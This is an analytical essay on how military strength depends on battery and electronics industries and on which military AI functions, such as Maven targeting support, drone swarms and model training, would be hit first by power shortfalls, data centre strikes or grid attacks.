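Krejsa and Benich argue that military strength increasingly depends on an industry they call "electrotech", which makes batteries, electric motors, small computers and power electronics (devices that convert and control electric current). The same parts go into phones, electric cars, drones and grid equipment, so a country that is good at making one product can move easily into the others. For example, the Chinese company Xiaomi went from making phones to making cars, and BYD, also Chinese, went from batteries to cars.

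Krejsa and Benich also argue that an army buys too few batteries in peacetime to support a large industry, so it depends on factories that civilian customers have already paid for. They compare this with Detroit's carmakers, which switched to making tanks and bombers in the Second World War. They criticise the United States for ending its subsidies to buyers of electric cars while the Pentagon was trying to secure more batteries, and they propose a tax credit for batteries of every kind. Atlantic Council research supports their account of China, where a national push for electric cars gave battery makers the customers they needed to expand.

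Military demand for batteries is small. Benchmark estimates that all the world's military drones used 1.7 GWh of batteries in 2025, about as much as 28,000 electric cars with 60 kWh batteries. The grid storage that Michigan regulators approved to help supply one Oracle data centre would hold more than three times as much, about 5.6 GWh, if it could run for four hours. Data centres may therefore compete with drones more for batteries than for electricity, at least where their batteries need the same materials.

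But small demand also weakens the case for a large domestic industry. The 340,000 drones that the Pentagon plans to buy under Drone Dominance would need about 0.15 GWh of cells if each had a battery like the Kolibri's. The United States could buy that many cells from allies or stockpile them. Some Ukrainian companies already use Samsung cells from South Korea or Molicel cells from Taiwan, and their packs cost about the same as foreign ones. The case would be stronger in a long war, when demand could be much higher and suppliers in Asia might be cut off. Zelensky's target of 20 million drones a year would need almost 9 GWh.

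Car batteries and drone batteries are also not always interchangeable. Many electric cars and most grid batteries now use lithium iron phosphate cells, which are cheap and durable but heavy for the energy they store. Drones usually need lighter cells with a lot of nickel or cobalt. A factory would have to change its materials and some of its equipment to switch from one to the other. A tax credit that supported every kind of battery might therefore expand production of the wrong kind for drones.

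Economists object more broadly that governments are bad at choosing which industries to support. SC World's *The Electric Tech Stack* argues that batteries, motors and power electronics go into so many products that the government doesn't have to pick a winner among them. That is a fair reply for the industry as a whole, but officials would still have to decide which parts and chemistries to subsidise. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment, McBride mentions that some people go further and suggest other countries should leave batteries to China. Skydio's experience shows the danger of relying on China alone, but not that the United States must make everything itself.

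Krejsa and Benich do not want to ban every Chinese part. They consider graphite and wire a slow-moving risk that a country can manage with stockpiles. They are more concerned about the software that controls batteries and navigation, because an attacker could exploit it in the first hours of a war. Under this approach, drone makers could keep buying simple parts from China while they look for other suppliers. But a long embargo on magnets, which contain no software, could still stop production once stocks ran out.

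The argument about industry is stronger than the claim that generating electricity is becoming a measure of national strength. Ukraine has become one of the world's largest drone makers despite its damaged grid, and its manufacturers worry far more about Chinese export licences than about power stations. But Ukraine had almost no battery or motor industry of its own when the war began. It has managed so far by importing the parts, so access to a battery and motor industry seems to matter more than having one at home.

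## Which military AI would a power shortfall reach first?

A sudden loss of power would first affect the systems that analyse intelligence and help officers choose targets. These systems run large models in distant data centres, and far fewer people now know how to do the work by hand. A shortfall caused by slow construction would mainly delay the next generation of military models. Drone swarms are much less exposed because they carry their own processors and batteries. The American armed forces use so little of the country's computing power that a general shortage need not affect them, provided the buildings they rely on have electricity.

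### AI in the war with Iran

The main American system for choosing targets is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It combines drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and other data on one map, where computer-vision models mark possible targets. The user selects a target, compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time, and orders the strike from the same screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, ten times what was possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

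Language models, a later addition to Maven, answer typed questions, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said AI cut work that took hours or days to seconds, and that people always made the final decision to fire (DefenseScoop).

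The number of targets does not show how well they were chosen. On the first day, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still did not mark the building as a school, and that it was put on an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision. American officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error, not new technology.

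It is also unclear which language model did the work. CSIS says Anthropic's Claude had powered Maven's language functions up to that point, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the department had depended on a single AI supplier. But in June Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a court that xAI's Grok had helped American forces strike 2,000 targets with over 2,000 munitions in the first four days. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) notes that Stanley did not explain what Grok did.

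### How much computing does Maven use?

Stanley also told the court that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network. This sounds like a lot, but it needs little power. Suppose each H100 chip handled only ten tokens a second, which is slow for a chip that serves many users at once, and drew 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling:

> 2 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 23,000 tokens a second
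>
> 23,000 ÷ 10 = 2,300 chips
>
> 2,300 chips × 1.5 kilowatts ≈ 3.5 megawatts

The estimate leaves out computer vision, other networks and busy hours. Even ten times the estimate, 35 megawatts, would be less than a quarter of the power xAI used to train Grok 4.

Stanley told Congress in May that the war had brought a fourfold rise in users and an eightfold rise in daily AI data consumption (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* reports that he called computing a bottleneck and said his biggest fear was failing to keep up with demand from the forces. He was asking for more computing at the time, and he did not say that any unit had gone without it.

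American agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud, in data centres physically separate from its commercial ones. Some computing is closer to the fighting. Stanley's office has been installing small computing nodes, linked to Maven, with units in the Middle East, and Amazon has chosen the weapons company Anduril as its preferred national security provider for mobile data centres (Novelly (2026), in *Anduril and Amazon’s mobile data center venture aims to bring edge computing*).

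### If construction is slow

The United States probably had about 20 GW of AI capacity at the end of 2025, so Maven's 3.5 MW would be about 0.02% of it. Plans for government computing suggest an upper limit on military AI capacity over the next few years. Amazon intends to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 GW of computing for its US government customers, including civilian agencies. The Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for government-owned AI data centres and chips, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. At Amazon's cost per gigawatt, that would buy about 0.8 GW.

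> 1.3 GW + 0.8 GW = 2.1 GW
>
> 2.1 GW ÷ 40 GW ≈ 5%

The 40 GW is roughly what the whole country would have by the end of 2026 if it added 20 GW during the year. Neither government plan will be complete by then, so the military share is probably below 1% today.

A user this small could be first in every queue with little loss to others. If power shortages halved the country's growth in AI capacity for a year, the 10 GW still added would be several times what the government plans to build. On this view, slow construction hurts AI companies and their customers but hardly affects the armed forces.

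One objection is that the armed forces take their best models from those same companies, so if power shortages slow the companies down, later military models will be weaker even if the military is first in the queue. Stanley made this argument to the court in a lawsuit over xAI's gas turbines at Southaven, Mississippi, which supply its Colossus 2 data centre. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April for installing the turbines without air permits. Stanley said that if the plant closed, xAI would lose capacity to train new versions of Grok, and the Pentagon would be less able to keep pace with its adversaries.

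That is the most direct official claim that losing a particular power plant would weaken the American military. But Stanley made it to help the government get the case dismissed, and he was describing future versions of Grok, not the one in use. The Pentagon has also agreed with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their technology on classified networks, so another company's model might take Grok's place. The court refused to stop the case, turning down the Justice Department on 19 October and xAI on 30 October (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). At least 495 megawatts of generation is at stake, but the NAACP is asking for pollution controls and fines, which would not necessarily close the plant.

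The reply is stronger if a shortage slows every American company at once. Even then, the armed forces might not notice for some time, because they already lag behind the most advanced commercial AI. In May 2026 the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies on classified networks could not use the newest versions of ChatGPT, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require buildings with liquid cooling and a lot of power. The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years to construct those buildings.

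This is the closest known case of a national security agency going without a better model partly because it lacked a powered building. Chips and money were also short. Priority on the public grid would not have solved the problem, because there was no suitable building to send the power to and cloud companies cannot quickly convert commercial data centres to classified work. The White House approved a $9 billion request to Congress and moved $800 million from other budgets. Meanwhile, the NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos, which also runs on older chips.

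Money could hold back some military AI before power does. *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that the Pentagon buys most software for its command staffs from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, and that the war with Iran drained those accounts. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells military planning software and would gain from the extra funding he wants. But the budget squeeze is real. The navy's top officer has confirmed cuts to exercises and flight hours.

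### If power is short at peak hours

When demand is about to exceed supply, a grid operator first calls on large customers that have agreed to use less. It then asks the public to save power. As a last resort, it tells utilities to switch off one district after another, usually for about an hour each. Utilities try to spare the lines that serve hospitals and other critical sites. Texas now makes large new users accept mandatory cuts, and PJM's board has proposed something similar. A data centre could therefore lose its grid supply before the houses around it do, even if some of its work is military.

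American law gives the government several ways to protect defence users:

- Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can order power stations to run and utilities to deliver electricity during an emergency.
- Section 215A of the same act allows broader orders to protect the supply to critical defence sites. The president must first declare a grid security emergency, which means an attack or a severe solar storm, so a heatwave would not qualify.
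- The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill defence orders before others.

In May 2025 an executive order also directed the energy department to start designating some AI data centres that work with its sites as critical defence facilities. Apart from orders that keep old plants running, none of these powers adds electricity during a shortage. They mostly move the shortage to other customers, which is easy when so few users are protected. Officials would still have to know which buildings to protect, because a company can't move a top-secret task to a commercial data centre that still has power.

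Most data centres also have their own backup. Batteries carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the fuel on site typically lasts one or two days. A large generator produces about 4 kWh from a litre of diesel:

> fuel for a 100-megawatt site = 100,000 kW ÷ 4 kWh per litre = 25,000 litres an hour

Two days would take 1.2 million litres of fuel. After that, the site would need a large road tanker every hour or so, when hospitals and water companies would want the same fuel. Peak-hour shortages rarely last longer than the fuel does, so an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post overstates the risk from them when it calls military systems that rely on fragile civilian grids "brittle by design". Some AI training sites operate without full backup power, but a training run saves its progress regularly and can resume after losing a few hours.

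### If the power suddenly stops

Backup generators do not help if the data centre itself is bombed. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the war, Iranian drones directly struck two Amazon cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone landing nearby damaged a third in Bahrain, Amazon confirmed (Fortune, 2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted power to the equipment.

Cloud companies divide each region into zones so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the strikes took two of AWS's three zones in the Emirates offline, and calls this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size. Banking and payments were among the services that failed (Kahn, 2026).

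The effect on American forces is unknown. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the military uses Amazon's cloud for an unclassified version of Claude, but did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its operations. The air campaign continued despite any losses. The military's most important computing may have been elsewhere, which would make the Gulf strikes a poor test of what happens when an enemy hits the facilities that house it.

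*Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Deptula, a retired American air force general, thinks a shortfall in data storage and computing "could be catastrophic" in a future war. He cites the Gulf strikes as proof that data centres are part of national power. The strikes show that an enemy considers data centres worth attacking, but nobody has reported a military failure as a result. Michael had a similar worry in March, when he asked what would have happened if the software had gone down during the fighting. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, he was thinking of restrictions in a supplier's contract, which can cut off a model as completely as a blackout can.

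An attack on the American grid could reach many data centres at once. Krejsa's *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future* reports that Chinese hackers have already got into the grid, and that only 10% to 20% of the electricity system comes under federal cybersecurity oversight, a figure that relies on a 2019 audit. Krejsa expects AI to make the grid a more attractive target. But getting into a network is easier than keeping the power off. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours. A data centre's backup diesel would outlast an outage that short. An attack that destroyed large transformers would be far more serious, because replacements take years to arrive.

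### Guam

The American island of Guam has major air and naval bases, and its small grid has no connection to any other. Bazilian and Matisek say that the grid is "falling critically short" and that this puts the bases at risk, though they give no figures. The island's demand peaks at roughly 260 megawatts, and most of its electricity comes from imported oil. Typhoon Mawar cut power to nearly all customers in May 2023, and repairs took weeks. That month, Microsoft reported that a Chinese hacking group it calls Volt Typhoon had targeted critical infrastructure on Guam.

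Guam is one of the few places where military computing could strain a whole power system. A 10-megawatt data centre would add about 4% to the island's peak demand, and a 100-megawatt one would add almost 40%. Commanders can avoid this by using models that run on the American mainland, so that Guam powers only the screens, radios and satellite terminals. But then they depend on undersea cables and satellites, which China could attack too. A smaller model on a local computer would be a useful backup, though its answers would be poorer.

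### Power and computing on military bases

Stanley's testimony describes the AI Arsenal, a plan for computing at three scales. National centres of more than 100 megawatts would train large models on classified data. They would sit next to power plants that the armed services plan to build on their bases. Regional centres of more than 10 megawatts would adapt those models for particular commands. The smallest units, of up to 1 megawatt, would travel by truck, ship or rail and analyse drone video even without an outside connection.

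One of the army's 9,500-litre fuel trucks could run a 1-megawatt unit in the field for about 31 hours, because field generators get only about 3.3 kWh from a litre of diesel. The same truckload could charge 10,000 drone batteries 13 times. Moving computing towards the front protects it from a broken link, but means supply convoys must carry more fuel.

The plan is mostly a budget request. Some of the money would come through the reconciliation bill, which Congress looks unlikely to pass. In the meantime, Stanley wants to use capacity companies already have instead of waiting three to five years for new sites.

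The army is also offering companies land. In March 2026 it chose developers for commercial data centres at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah (DefenseScoop). A wider call to industry, covering data centres and factory upgrades among other things, drew 200 proposals (Myers, 2026, *The Army wants to build a better data center*). In November the army offered sites at nine more installations and said it would not consider a data centre without its own power generation (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). That condition keeps the projects from competing with the bases for grid power. But the developers would run the data centres as businesses, so the army would not automatically get to use the computers.

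Small nuclear reactors could power a base without the grid or fuel convoys. An executive order of May 2025 requires the army to have one running at a domestic base by 30 September 2028. The Pentagon's Project Pele is a transportable reactor designed to produce 1 to 5 megawatts, and its manufacturer began making the core in July 2025. One such reactor could run several of the smallest computing units, but a national centre would need at least 20 reactors.

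Microgrids are a more ordinary remedy, but most American bases still lack one. Federal law requires that, by the end of the 2030 financial year, every base have power for its critical missions 99.9% of the time, which allows less than nine hours of outages a year. Army policy also calls for bases to keep critical missions powered for at least 14 days if the grid fails. A commercial data centre's diesel normally runs out much sooner, so the remote computers there may well shut down before the command post that uses them.

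### Which functions are most exposed?

The ranking below is based on how much remote computing each function needs, how soon its users would notice losing it, and what they could do instead. No armed force has published its power use by function, so the order is a judgement.

| Rank | Function | What a shortfall would do | What users could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Targeting support and live intelligence analysis | Stop the work within minutes if backup fails | Work by hand, much more slowly |
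| 2 | Training new military models | Delay them by months if construction is slow | Keep using current models |
| 3 | Cyber operations | Reduce the number of systems that AI can search for flaws | Use older chips or search later |
| 4 | Planning and logistics | Delay plans by hours | Have staff write the plans |
| 5 | Target recognition on vehicles | Delay software updates | Fly with the last version |
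| 6 | Drone swarms | Delay updates and reduce information about targets | Fly with onboard software |

A power shortfall would reach AI targeting first, because an army could not replace it with people quickly enough. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using the AI system Maven and about 20 staff matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 people, according to CSIS. If Maven failed in the middle of a campaign, the corps could not find the roughly 2,000 people needed to replace it in time. Training AI models uses far more electricity than targeting does, but a three-month delay to a new model would be a smaller problem in a war than losing updates to the target list.

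Cyber operations could rank higher in the table because defending a network under attack can't wait for power to return, although searching an enemy's software for flaws usually can. Planning ranks lower because most plans can wait a few hours, although a staff that has used AI for years may have forgotten how to work quickly without it.

A power shortfall would reach drone swarms last because their software takes little electricity to train, their batteries can charge from generators, and they can follow simple rules on board in flight. But Mako, in Small Wars Journal, considers small surveillance drones and uncrewed boats the most strained of all when they operate far away, because they have little power on board and rely on satellite links to distant computers. A swarm of such drones or boats would belong near the top of the table.

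Stanley's testimony also describes using large computers to identify enemy equipment and coordinate large swarms. If a swarm got its targets from Maven and the data centre lost power, the drones could still fly, but they would be searching where the enemy had been several hours earlier.
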